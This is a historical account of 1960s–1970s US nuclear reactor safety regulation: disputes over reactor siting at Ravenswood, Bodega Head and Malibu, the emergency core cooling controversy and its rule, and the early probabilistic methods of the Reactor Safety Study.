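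Forbes's argument left out this difference between sites. In open country, a small leak could thin out before it reached many people, and officials could evacuate those at risk. At Ravenswood they would have had to evacuate millions. Containment that was good enough at one site could therefore be inadequate at another.

Residents opposed the plant without waiting for the technical review. In February 1963, 250 to 300 people came through sleet and snow to a meeting in a Queens church, where they applauded every speaker who opposed the plant. A city councilman introduced a bill to ban industrial reactors from New York. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told a congressional committee that he "would not dream of living" in Queens if the company built a large reactor there. Forbes told the same committee that some of the public's questions about radiation were "rather silly."

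The company withdrew its application in January 1964 and said it could buy cheaper hydroelectric power from Canada. The New York Times reported that this power would cost 5 to 6 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.5 to 7 for Ravenswood. But the Canadian price covered delivery only to the edge of the company's territory, and the company had justified Ravenswood by the cost of bringing power from there into the city. A member of the ACRS noticed the inconsistency. Walker concludes that the regulators' private warnings were a major, perhaps decisive, reason for the withdrawal.

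### An unwritten limit on city sites

The withdrawal left the AEC without a ruling on city reactors, and Boston Edison soon proposed a reactor nine miles from the center of Boston. About a million people lived within ten miles of the site. In early 1965 Harold Price's regulatory staff drafted a policy that would exclude nuclear plants from large cities until engineers had more experience with the new safeguards. The staff expected that to take about ten years.

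The staff assumed that a major accident would do no more harm in a city than 20 or 30 miles outside it. They worried more about smaller accidents, which seemed more likely and would be easier to handle at a rural site. Price also wanted a firm rule to spare companies the expense of a long review that ended in rejection.

The commissioners would not adopt a ban on city reactors. The ACRS also opposed a ban, although it thought city reactors should closely copy designs with a good operating record. The AEC's reactor development division warned that a ban would harm the public image of reactor safety. So in January 1966 Richard Doan, the head of reactor licensing, told Boston Edison in a meeting that his staff would not approve the site. He added that nobody at the AEC wanted to say officially that large reactors in cities were unacceptable. The company moved its project to Plymouth, Massachusetts.

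Later that year the staff decided to oppose any large reactor at a site with more people around it than Indian Point, where Consolidated Edison was planning a second reactor. They used this standard to turn away a plant at Burlington, New Jersey, 17 miles from Philadelphia. When Commonwealth Edison then applied to build two reactors at Zion, Illinois, the staff accepted the site as comparable to Indian Point.

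| | Indian Point II | Zion |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical output (megawatts) | 873 | 1,040 for each of two reactors |
| People within 1 mile | 1,080 | 1,260 |
| People within 4 miles | 38,730 | 38,855 |
| People within 10 miles | 155,510 | 200,000 |

Zion had almost 30 percent more people within ten miles, and its reactors were larger. The staff required extra iodine filters but then added Zion to the benchmark for later sites. An unwritten limit could change this way without a formal proposal. Still, the limit kept reactors out of the big cities, and by the end of the decade most utilities had stopped proposing sites there.

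### The fault in the shaft

PG&E chose a much emptier site, Bodega Head, a rocky peninsula about 50 miles northwest of San Francisco, next to a fishing village that then had 350 people. The company planned to build a 325-megawatt (electric) boiling-water reactor there, about 1,000 feet from the western edge of the San Andreas fault zone. The siting rule advised staying at least a quarter of a mile (1,320 feet) from an active fault, but the AEC's staff considered the shortfall minor.

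The ACRS gave tentative approval in April 1963, provided that the reactor and turbine buildings did not stand on an active fault. It asked for a careful examination of the rock as PG&E dug. The fault condition was more specific than the one in the Detroit permit, and geologists could check it before anyone poured concrete. PG&E did not need a permit to dig and had already started a shaft that was eventually 73 feet deep.

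The plant's opponents had first objected that it would damage the coast. The AEC could not consider scenery, so the opponents turned to the risk of earthquakes. Their organizer, David Pesonen, sent photographs of the site to Pierre Saint-Amand, a Navy seismologist. Bay Nature's *The Ballad of Bodega Head* says Saint-Amand had heard about the project on his car radio. He inspected the shaft and announced in August 1963 that he had seen a "spectacular fault" in it.

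A few days later Julius Schlocker of the U.S. Geological Survey and Don Tocher, a consultant to PG&E, found a fault in the shaft wall that ran down into the bedrock. Nobody could tell whether it was still active. PG&E said the fault had probably not moved for tens of thousands of years. Jerry Eaton, the Survey's senior seismologist, argued that because nobody could rule out the worst case at the site, "we must recognize that it might" occur.

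Further study did not settle the matter. Two Berkeley geologists who had opposed the site changed their minds after inspecting it, because they saw no sign that the ground there had ever moved far. U.S. Geological Survey researchers examined places on the Point Reyes Peninsula, to the southeast, where the 1906 earthquake had broken the ground outside the main fault zone. Schlocker told the AEC's staff that the chance of such a break on Bodega Head was "very low," and that the fault in the shaft was even less likely to move, but he would not dismiss either possibility.

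### A building that could slide

The experts also disagreed about how large an earthquake the plant should withstand. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff set out the competing figures for the ACRS in *Bodega Head Nuclear Power Plant* (1964). Engineers measure shaking in g, the acceleration of a falling object.

| | PG&E's consultants | Federal surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking | 0.33 g | 0.67 g, with peaks up to 1.0 g |
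| Movement along a break under the reactor | A few inches | 2.5 to 3 feet |
| Height of a tsunami | 15 feet | 50 feet |

PG&E did not think the earthquake described by the surveys was credible, but agreed to design for it. Its engineers proposed to set the containment building on a bed of specially selected sand in a concrete-lined pit, with three feet of clearance around it. If the rock broke and shifted, the pit could move without striking the building. The building might tilt or turn, but the company expected it to remain leak-tight.

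The pipes were a harder problem. Steam had to travel from the reactor to a turbine on separate foundations, so the main pipes needed to be flexible enough to absorb three feet of movement without breaking. But flexible pipes can swing violently when the ground shakes, so engineers also had to damp them. PG&E planned strong anchors on both sides of the containment wall to keep the pipes from tearing it. Nathan Newmark, a civil engineer advising the AEC, reviewed the proposal and concluded that the containment could survive if the designers gave special attention to the pipes and a few other items.

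On October 20, 1964, the ACRS accepted the design. In its letter, in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the committee called the assumed earthquake "very conservative" and warned against using it as a precedent elsewhere. It listed experimental verification of the earthquake features among the matters still needing attention, but found reasonable assurance that the plant could run without undue hazard.

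The AEC's staff accepted much of the same evidence. Earlier that month they had told the ACRS that the design was "technically feasible" and that the chance of an earthquake causing a release appeared "quite low." They were satisfied that the plant could withstand severe shaking, but decided they could not rely on it to survive a three-foot break in the ground, because nobody could test the design. A large reactor, they wrote, should not be "a pioneering construction effort based on unverified engineering principles." The AEC published both opinions on October 27.

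The ACRS's case depended on a large margin in the assumed earthquake. If the ground was likely to move by a few inches at most, a building designed for three feet allowed for far more movement than expected. But that margin was not evidence of how a reactor building on sand would behave if the ground did move three feet.

How much this matters depends on how often the ground would move. If the sand bed had an even chance of failing in a three-foot break, and such a break occurred under the reactor once in 100,000 years, the containment would fail from that cause once in 200,000 years. If the break occurred once in 1,000 years, the containment would fail once in 2,000. Neither the ACRS nor the staff gave such figures, so they could agree that a large movement was unlikely and still disagree about whether to approve the plant.

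PG&E withdrew on October 30. It called the staff's doubt "a minority view" but said it did not want to build a plant whose safety was in substantial doubt. The trade journal *Electrical World* complained that the AEC had damaged confidence in its competence by airing an internal disagreement. In a draft reply that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later released, the AEC called such disagreement a strength of separate reviews. Airing the disagreement let companies and the public see how uncertain the judgment was, but it also left PG&E to choose between abandoning the site and defending it at a contested hearing.

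### Why the AEC's staff drew the line here

The AEC had accepted untested protections before. Its siting rule assumed that a containment would hold after the core melted, which nobody had tested at full scale. The staff acknowledged that no finished plant could be tested against an earthquake, and that they had accepted this risk as reasonable elsewhere. So the lack of a full test cannot by itself explain their decision at Bodega Bay.

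Engineers had better indirect evidence about shaking. They had recordings of earthquakes, including one at El Centro, California, in 1940, and knew how to calculate the stresses on a structure. They had little or no precedent for letting the ground slide under a reactor. The safeguard was also more likely to be needed than most. A containment has to hold only after something else has failed badly. But the staff thought it almost certain that one or more severe earthquakes would shake Bodega Head during the plant's life, even though few would break the ground beneath it.

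The number of people exposed was decisive at Ravenswood but not at Bodega Bay, where the staff described the isolation as fairly good. The staff were more lenient about a reactor near Malibu, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) described in its *Report on City of Los Angeles* (1964) as 29 miles west of the city. Walker notes that both the ACRS and the staff supported the plant even though the population around Malibu did not meet the siting guidelines.

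The outside experts mattered more in that comparison. At Malibu the Geological Survey again called the chance of ground movement "very low," but the staff understood the danger to be much smaller than at Bodega Bay and asked the Survey to say "negligible" instead. The Survey agreed, and the staff did not require the Malibu plant to withstand ground movement. The Malibu applicant passed the staff's review with no specific provision for movement, while PG&E had failed with a design for three feet of movement that two leading engineers supported.

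This could be reasonable if the danger at Malibu was far smaller, but it made the applicant's duty to design for ground movement depend on whether the danger was judged "negligible." In 1966 a licensing board reclassified the danger and required a new design. The commissioners upheld the board in 1967, and the city's utility abandoned the project three years later.

Public opposition helped bring such doubts into the open. A reactor at San Onofre, south of Los Angeles, met almost no protest and received its permit in February 1964. Nobody raised ground movement during its review, but federal scientists had also found little sign of earthquake activity there, so the site was not equivalent to Bodega Bay. Walker thinks the protests at Bodega Bay had an important influence, although he says nobody can measure it precisely. Protest alone did not persuade the staff, who supported the proposed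 Malibu reactor despite organized opposition.

It also helped that the companies had alternatives. In their October report on Bodega Bay, the staff had asked whether the public benefit justified the site if PG&E could build somewhere with less earthquake danger. PG&E had already arranged enough generating capacity elsewhere for the next several years. It had spent about $4 million on Bodega Head but had not built the reactor, so stopping the project did not leave a finished plant idle.

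## Core melting and the emergency cooling dispute, 1965–1973

In its 1962 siting rule, the AEC assumed an accident in which the core melted but the containment held. The reactors running at the time produced about 200 megawatts of electricity or less, and AEC experts had good reason to think their containments would survive a core melt. By 1966 utilities were ordering plants five times as large, and the ACRS had begun to doubt that the containments of these plants would survive one.

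### Five times the size

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. Walker explains that the company expected to lose money but hoped to show utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies sold twelve such plants in three years, at a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars. Utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up 49 percent of the generating capacity they ordered.

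Manufacturers promised cheap power largely because a large plant costs less to build per kilowatt than a small one. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, ordered two reactors of 1,065 megawatts each. The manufacturers designed by extrapolation, scaling up the parts of a small plant, with allowances for error, instead of waiting to learn how a medium-sized one performed. They had built coal plants this way since the early 1950s, and by the late 1960s the method was causing trouble in those plants too. One utility executive said his company had hoped its huge new coal units would run like the old ones, but "they sure as hell don't."

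By the time Oyster Creek began commercial operation in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Edson Case, who by 1967 ran the AEC's reactor standards division, said that his staff could extrapolate from existing plants to the new ones, but that the real question was "how much confidence can one place in these extrapolations."

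The regulatory staff who had to answer that question were short of time. Walker and Wellock report that the staff grew by about 50 percent between 1965 and 1970 while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, so each employee had four to five times as much work. The average review of a construction permit lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition."

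### How a melted core could break out

A larger core gives off more decay heat. An hour after shutdown, a reactor rated at 3,200 megawatts of heat still produces about 64 megawatts, compared with about 13 for the first Dresden reactor. Carrying away 64 megawatts by boiling would require about 100 tons of water to reach the core every hour. Manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion to the reactors, so each cubic foot would have to absorb more heat and pressure in an accident.

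The accident that worried the ACRS would unfold in four steps:

1. The largest coolant pipe breaks, and the reactor loses most of its water.
2. The emergency cooling fails. The zirconium cladding around the fuel grows hot enough to react with steam, which produces hydrogen and still more heat.
3. The fuel melts, collects at the bottom of the steel vessel and melts through it.
4. The molten mass drops onto the concrete floor of the containment.

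The molten fuel could then melt through the concrete and sink into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome," because the fuel would be heading toward the other side of the earth. They expected it to solidify within 100 feet, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, part of an online history of reactor safety research. They worried more about the heat the fuel would release inside the building. The fuel might also fall into water and cause a steam explosion, or hydrogen might burn or explode.

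The AEC had treated the containment as a separate protection that would hold whatever happened to the core. Suppose that a core melts once in 10,000 years and that the containment fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the two failures are unrelated, a large release happens once in a million years:

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

If the melted core itself breaks the containment, nearly every melt leads to a large release, and a large release happens about once in 10,000 years. The risk is then a hundred times as high, even though the core melts no more often.

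This also undermined the siting calculation, which assumed that the containment would stay intact around a melted core. In a large plant, engineers could count on that only if something stopped the melting in time. The AEC kept using the rule anyway.

### The letter that the ACRS did not send

The ACRS first questioned the containment because of a different accident, a sudden rupture of the reactor vessel. In *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), a letter to the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, the committee noted that designers considered such a rupture "incredible" and generally did not design the containment to survive one. A bursting vessel might hurl its lid through the containment wall and leave nothing to hold the cooling water. The committee agreed that a rupture was very unlikely, but wanted future designs to allow for it as reactors became larger, more numerous and closer to cities.

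One industry representative, whom Walker does not name, complained about the committee's members: "They should have to prove the justification of their question." He said manufacturers always had to prove things, while the committee could "just think, opine." The AEC and the mechanical engineers' society later tightened the standards for building and inspecting vessels. By 1968 the committee was largely satisfied with that work, but it saw less progress on designs that could survive a rupture.

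In 1966 the committee reviewed a third reactor at Dresden and a second at Indian Point. Dresden 3 was to be identical to Dresden 2, which the AEC had already approved. Committee member Theos Thompson expected "a very easy time." But in June some members asked what a melted core would do to the plant, and neither Commonwealth Edison nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer. The committee postponed its decision on both reactors.

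General Electric then added a system to flood Dresden's core with water, alongside the sprays it had already planned. For Indian Point, Westinghouse proposed two flooding systems and a "core catcher," a water-cooled structure under the vessel to hold and solidify molten fuel. Neither company claimed it could reliably control a melted core, and both relied on preventing melting. In a later review, the ACRS agreed with Consolidated Edison that Indian Point could do without the catcher.

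Later in 1966 Westinghouse introduced accumulators, tanks of water under gas pressure that would empty into the vessel without pumps. The ACRS accepted them, but noted that if a pipe broke where cool water returned to the vessel, much of the accumulators' water might flow out through the break before it reached the core.

The committee finished its *Report on Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (1966) in August, after a special two-day meeting, and endorsed both plants. Some members had linked their approval to a strongly worded letter that the committee planned to send to Seaborg. The draft called for better emergency cooling and for reactors that could survive a melted core even if that cooling failed, with both to reach "a high state of development" within two years.

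On September 8 the commissioners asked the committee to withhold the letter. They feared the public would misunderstand it, especially since some people already opposed the Indian Point reactor. Seaborg thought the letter could hurt the industry, and he offered to set up a task force instead. The committee agreed, though some members protested.

In October the committee sent a milder letter, *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966), which asked for prompt research on how large masses of molten fuel would react with water and steam. It also pointed out that applicants used various methods to calculate accidents, and that there were usually no standard ones. It suggested that the AEC write a set of reference problems for every applicant to solve, so that reviewers could judge how conservative each method was. Without these problems, a reviewer could not easily tell whether one plant's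 claimed margin was larger than another's.

### The Ergen report

William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at the Oak Ridge laboratory, led the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutes. Ergen warned the ACRS that such a group's report might be "too optimistic." The AEC had asked for an answer in about two months but did not publish the report until October 1967, a year after it set up the group.

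The task force found that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, engineers knew too little "to conclude with certainty" that the containment would hold. The molten fuel might break through within a few hours to a few days. No official body had said this in public before. In the earlier Brookhaven drafts, which the AEC had kept from the public, radioactive material escaped through an opening such as a door left ajar, not through one made by the accident itself.

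The task force still placed "sufficient reliance" on existing emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown, based mainly on small laboratory experiments. Ergen and a minority of his colleagues thought many of its conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact," and considered dissenting formally until the others agreed to some changes. The report recommended more research on emergency cooling and stricter standards for pipes, pumps and valves. It proposed only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could survive a meltdown, although these were what the ACRS most wanted.

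The AEC published the report as quietly as it could. Its press release did not indicate what the report had found, and officials withdrew the document number that would have made the report easier to obtain. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the task force had been too optimistic about emergency cooling and told the ACRS that "existing test data fall short." But the staff kept recommending construction permits for plants with cooling systems like those of Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2, because they considered the designs conservative enough while testing continued.

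### Defense in depth and the single-failure rule

The AEC described its general approach as defense in depth, which meant equipping a plant with a series of "independent, redundant, and diverse" safety systems. Systems are independent if the failure of one does not cause the failure of another, redundant if a plant has more of them than it needs, and diverse if they work in different ways. An internal AEC committee wrote in 1969 that the "first line of defense" deserved the most attention, meaning careful design and construction that would keep accidents from starting. Emergency cooling and containment were backups in case the first line failed.

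The Ergen report had shown that these last two protections were not independent. After a pipe broke, the containment could hold in steam and radioactive gas only if the cooling kept the core from melting. A plant therefore had fewer independent barriers between a serious accident and the public, even though it had as much safety equipment as before.

Meanwhile, the AEC was writing down what it expected of every design. It published 27 General Design Criteria for comment in 1965 and expanded them to 70 in 1967. In February 1971 it issued a list of 55, which became Appendix A to Part 50 of its regulations. The criteria set broad aims, such as "abundant" emergency cooling, and left the methods to the designer. Stephen Hanauer, then a member of the ACRS, called an earlier version "pious platitudes" but saw no great harm in it.

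The ACRS had strongly supported a draft criterion that the containment should prevent a large release of radioactivity even if emergency cooling failed. That would have made the two protections independent again. But no existing design could meet it, so the final wording was vaguer.

The criteria also contained the single-failure rule. A designer had to assume that one component of a safety system would fail when needed, and show that the rest of the system could still do the job. If one event disabled several components, that counted as a single failure.

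This rule was easy to check and ensured that a plant had spare equipment, but a pump that failed once in ten attempts satisfied it as easily as one that failed once in a thousand. In an early recognition of common-cause failure, the AEC acknowledged that it had not yet worked out how to protect against failures that disabled even redundant systems, but it told applicants to consider them anyway.

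### Testing the last protection

Once the AEC depended on emergency cooling to protect the containment, it needed evidence that the cooling would work. It planned to get this from the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT) in Idaho, a small working reactor designed to produce 50 megawatts of heat. The original plan was to break a pipe, withhold the emergency water and study the melted core. In 1967 the AEC changed LOFT's main purpose to testing the emergency cooling, which forced its contractor to redesign much of the equipment.

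That redesign practically halted construction for two years. Poor management by the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, and the AEC's insistence on commercial quality standards for the test reactor caused further delays. The AEC had hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965. By early 1970 it did not expect to run the main nuclear tests until late 1974.

Money for safety research was also short. The White House's Bureau of the Budget asked why this spending should keep growing when the AEC was already issuing "substantial numbers" of licenses for reactors it had judged safe. The AEC answered that construction permits did not allow a reactor to operate and that many safety questions were still open. But Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, was also under pressure to produce a commercial breeder reactor, and he moved money to that work. Spending on safety research for ordinary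 water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

Reactor manufacturers mostly thought the tests unnecessary. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry panel on safety research, argued that the AEC spent too much effort on highly unlikely accidents. He said researchers could not simulate the instant, complete break of a large pipe "because things don't break that way." He may have been right, but he had no reliable estimate of how often pipes would break.

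### Nine inches of core

While LOFT was under construction, researchers in Idaho ran smaller "semiscale" tests to prepare for it. In November and December 1970, they ran four of these tests on emergency cooling. They heated a model core with electricity, let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the incoming water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. In February 1971 the researchers reported that the tests showed "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant."

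The apparatus was a poor model of a power station. Its core was 9 inches long, one-sixteenth the length of a real one, and its water flowed through a single loop of pipe. A commercial plant of this type had two to four loops, so if one broke, water from the others might still reach the core.

But nobody had predicted the result. Engineers relied on computer programs to show that emergency cooling would work in a full-sized plant, and the tests cast doubt on the methods behind those programs. One scientist who worked on the tests was fairly sure that emergency water would reach the core in a real plant, but he said, "Our difficulty is that we can't quantify the margin of safety we have."

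The single-failure rule could not have prevented this problem, because the water missed the core without any pump or valve failing. A second pump would not have helped if its water had also escaped through the break. The ACRS had recognized in 1966 that water from the accumulators might escape this way, but it approved the design before anyone tested it.

Oak Ridge researchers also found in early 1971 that the fuel's cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Manufacturers held that it would survive as long as it stayed below 2,700°F (1,480°C). If brittle cladding shattered, the fuel could collapse into a heap that water could not flow through. The cladding might also swell by more than 100 percent and narrow the channels between the rods. In industry tests it had swelled by at most 60 percent.

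Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, told the ACRS in March that his staff was no longer sure of its position and doubted it could testify "with reasonable assurance" that the cooling was adequate in several plants awaiting licenses. He asked a task force under Hanauer, by then his technical adviser, to report within a month. Hanauer soon learned that the Idaho researchers had taken the test apparatus apart to build a better one, and that there was no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT there were about to lose their jobs.

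### Rules before answers

The AEC tried to keep the test results secret, even from Congress's Joint Committee. Two committee members heard about them on a visit to Idaho, and Seaborg then wrote to the committee's chairman that the margins might be smaller than predicted. *The Washington Post* put the story on its front page on May 26, 1971. In April, about two months after the Idaho report, Seaborg had assured President Nixon that the probability of an accident was "so small it's difficult to estimate."

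On June 19, before Hanauer's group had finished its work, the AEC issued interim criteria that took effect immediately. Owners had to show by calculation that, after a large pipe break, the cladding would stay below 2,300°F, no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam, and it would cool before it became brittle. For pressurized-water reactors, the calculation had to assume that all the emergency water injected while the vessel was still losing pressure, between a quarter and a third of the total supply, would escape through the break.

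Owners could meet the limits by running their reactors at lower power. The expected cuts ranged from 2 percent at Indian Point 2 to 7 or 8 percent at two reactors in Florida. Even these cuts alarmed utilities, some of which were already short of generating capacity.

Walker concludes that the AEC acted so quickly mainly for political reasons. The Joint Committee was about to open hearings on licensing, Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor, and the AEC wanted to reassure the boards that ruled on individual licenses. The staff also argued on technical grounds that these conservative limits would keep the plants safe until better evidence was available. But some members of Hanauer's own group thought the computer programs were too unreliable to support such limits.

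In July the Union of Concerned Scientists published a report that called emergency cooling systems "likely to fail" and demanded a halt to new operating licenses. The tests did not justify such a strong claim, because their design made it unusually easy for water to bypass the core. But William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, privately raised some of the same objections. His researchers doubted that a limit of 2,300°F would always keep the cladding from turning brittle. In December 1971 the board reviewing Indian Point 2 said it did not have enough information to grant the license.

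### 135 days of hearings

The AEC decided to settle the matter for all plants at once and opened a public hearing in January 1972. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, whose technical adviser was the Union of Concerned Scientists. The members of the hearing board were AEC employees, but Ford and Kendall, who wrote for the Union, considered this the first hearing in which the public could investigate how the AEC made its safety policy.

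The hearing took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to *Seventies*, another part of the online history. Some of the damage to the AEC came from allegations, published in *Science* magazine, that Shaw's division had diverted money from water-reactor safety to the breeder and had forbidden safety researchers to contact the regulatory staff directly. If the allegations were true, the officials judging the cooling systems could not freely question the people testing them. In 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, removed water-reactor safety research from Shaw's control and pushed for much more funding.

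The AEC announced the final rule in December 1973. Section 50.46 of the AEC's regulations set the limits, and Appendix K specified how applicants were to do the calculation. The rule lowered the maximum cladding temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (1,204°C). It kept the limit on hydrogen from the reaction between cladding and steam at 1 percent of what the cladding could produce if all of it reacted. It also added a limit on oxidation, in which steam turns the metal into a brittle oxide, of 17 percent of the cladding's original thickness at any point.

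The oxidation limit dealt with a weakness that the Oak Ridge tests had exposed. Cladding can become brittle after a short time at a high temperature or a longer time at a lower one, so a temperature limit alone cannot prevent embrittlement. An oxidation limit accounts for both factors because the amount of oxidation depends on time and temperature.

Appendix K also built margins into the calculation. An applicant had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 percent of its licensed power and that decay heat from fission products was 1.2 times the figure in a standard the American Nuclear Society had proposed in 1971. For a reactor producing 64 megawatts of decay heat an hour after shutdown, the factor of 1.2 alone meant planning for about 77 megawatts. The applicant also had to assume the most damaging single failure in the cooling equipment and, for a pressurized-water reactor,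 subtract the emergency water lost during the first phase of the accident.

### Margin and ignorance

These margins dealt with two kinds of uncertainty. Physicists had been calculating decay heat since before the first power reactors and knew roughly how large their errors might be, so a 20 percent allowance was a reasonable way to cover them. But engineers' calculations had failed to predict that emergency water could bypass the core, and adding a percentage to the decay heat would not have revealed the problem. Once engineers had seen it happen, they could assume the worst and subtract the lost water from their calculations.

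Later tests supported the rule. LOFT ran its first nuclear test of a large break in December 1978, five years after the AEC adopted the rule. By the end of 1982, researchers had completed 43 tests of various kinds there. *Seventies* reports that the large-break tests confirmed that Appendix K was conservative and allowed engineers to measure by how much. LOFT had only about one-sixtieth the power of a commercial reactor, so engineers still had to extrapolate. But its results were much better evidence than those from the 9-inch core, and they suggest that the margins in the final rule covered much of what the AEC did not know about a large pipe break.

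Before 1971, the AEC relied on safety margins in emergency cooling systems that no one had tested in a working reactor after a pipe break. Its staff described the systems as conservatively designed, and that confidence made the tests seem less urgent. Each license the AEC granted also implied that it already knew enough, which made it harder to argue for research to check the designs. Budget officials asked why the AEC needed the research if it was already granting licenses. After the semiscale results became public, critics reversed the question and asked why the AEC was granting licenses if it still needed the research.

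The AEC could have kept licensing plants at reduced power while it published the test results and paid for more tests. This would have avoided a halt to licensing, which a defender of the AEC could argue would have deprived the country of electricity it needed. The AEC chose that kind of power limit only after the secret became public, when it had to defend its margins to people who had just learned that it could not measure them. A defender could also argue that the cooling systems were probably adequate all along, and Walker notes that the technical problems eventually proved solvable.

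The final rule also concentrated engineers' attention on the sudden break of a very large pipe. They assumed that a plant that could survive this could cope with lesser accidents, although a much smaller leak led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. To compare the dangers of large and small breaks, the AEC needed to know how often pipes of each size would break and how often the emergency cooling would then fail. Section 50.46 did not require applicants to estimate either figure, even though the containment now depended on the cooling.

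## The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), 1972–1979

In March 1972, while the emergency cooling hearings were under way, Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. They planned a study that would estimate how often a major reactor accident might happen and how much harm it would do. Hanauer was not sure it could be done. According to Wellock, he wrote, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The AEC went ahead, and its successor, the NRC, published the result in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400).

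### Why the AEC wanted a probability

Alvin Weinberg, director of the Oak Ridge laboratory, recalled that before the 1966 debate over core melting, the AEC could say even the worst accident would do no harm outside the plant. Afterward it had to say a severe accident was possible but very unlikely, and it had no calculation to support this claim.

The AEC also faced outside pressure to study reactor accidents. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to report on the environmental effects of their projects. The AEC left the worst reactor accidents out of these reports because it judged their probability to be about 1 in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to justify that figure with more than judgment, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards. The AEC had also promised Senator Gravel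 a replacement for WASH-740, its 1957 accident study.

Some officials mainly wanted better publicity. Dixy Lee Ray called WASH-740 an "albatross around our necks," and the AEC's general manager hoped the new study would bury it. Commissioner James Ramey, who remembered the unpublished update of 1965, feared another embarrassment and withheld his support until May 1973. Rasmussen, who had done little of the analysis by then, told the commissioners that an accident with serious health effects might happen once in a million years at each reactor. That September he told Congress that he expected the results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

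### Farmer's curve

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, had already proposed a way to use such numbers. In 1967 he criticized regulators for arbitrarily choosing a few accidents for a plant to withstand and dismissing the rest as incredible. He wanted them to consider the whole range of possible accidents, each with its probability and consequences.

Farmer drew a limit line on a graph of accident frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released. Accidents above the line were too frequent for their size. A line that gave every accident the same average harm would require a release ten times as large to be ten times as rare. Farmer made his line steeper because he believed people minded one large accident more than many small ones. Such a line might allow a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years, but one of 10,000 curies only once in 30,000 years.

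With this method, a regulator no longer had to decide whether an accident was credible, and small, frequent mishaps counted alongside large, rare ones. But someone still had to judge where the line should go and estimate a frequency for every accident. The AEC's staff had adopted an informal target of at most one major accident per million years at each reactor, and at most one per ten million years for any single type of major accident.

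### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Bell Labs had developed fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile program. The team first planned to use them for the whole analysis, but found them poorly suited to tracing how one system's failure affected the others. It therefore adapted event trees from the branching diagrams that businesses already used to compare decisions.

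Take again the imaginary plant with two emergency pumps and a pipe that breaks once in 1,000 years. Suppose this time that both pumps need electric power, which fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The event tree for a broken pipe has three branches:

| Electric power | Emergency pumps | Result | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | At least one works | The core stays cool | About once in 1,000 years |
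| Works | Both fail | The core melts | Depends on the fault tree |
| Fails | Cannot run | The core melts | Once in 10 million years |

There is no fourth branch, because no pump can run without power. In a similar example with four safety systems, Rasmussen's team cut 16 mathematically possible branches to 7 by removing the ones that made no physical sense.

The analyst uses a fault tree to estimate the missing number. Each pump can fail in any of three ways: its motor does not start (4 times in 1,000), someone has left its valve closed (3 in 1,000), or it is out of service for maintenance (3 in 1,000). Any one of these is enough to disable the pump, so the analyst adds their probabilities and gets 1 in 100. The plant loses its emergency water only if both pumps fail. If they fail independently, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

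But suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a mechanic who leaves both valves closed after a test. The chance of losing both pumps from a shared cause is then:

1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

The pumps can also fail separately at the same time, but this adds less than a tenth to this figure. The pumps fail together about once in 1,000 demands, ten times as often as before, and the second branch leads to a core melt about once in a million years instead of once in 10 million. Adding a third pump with the same weakness would hardly help. A calculation that assumed independent failures would give one failure of all three pumps in a million demands, but the shared cause would still disable them about once in 1,000.

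### How the study bounded shared causes

Engineers had few measurements of that "tenth." Rasmussen's team called common-cause failure "common-mode failure" and considered it the most uncertain part of their work. Where they could identify a shared cause, they included it in the trees. At the Surry plant in Virginia, two reactors shared a backup diesel generator that could serve only one of them at a time. If power from outside the plant failed, one reactor could lose electricity to some of its backup feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators that carry away decay heat. The team estimated that the backup feedwater system would fail about once in 25,000 demands with outside power and once in 6,700 without it.

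Where they could not identify the causes, they set limits. In their earthquake analysis, they took a figure of 1 in 1,000 for the chance that a strong earthquake would disable a given safety system, and assumed that the core would melt only if two systems failed. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing both was 1 in a million. If one failure always accompanied the other, it was 1 in 1,000. The team thought neither extreme was likely and took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together:

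√(1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000) = about 1/32,000

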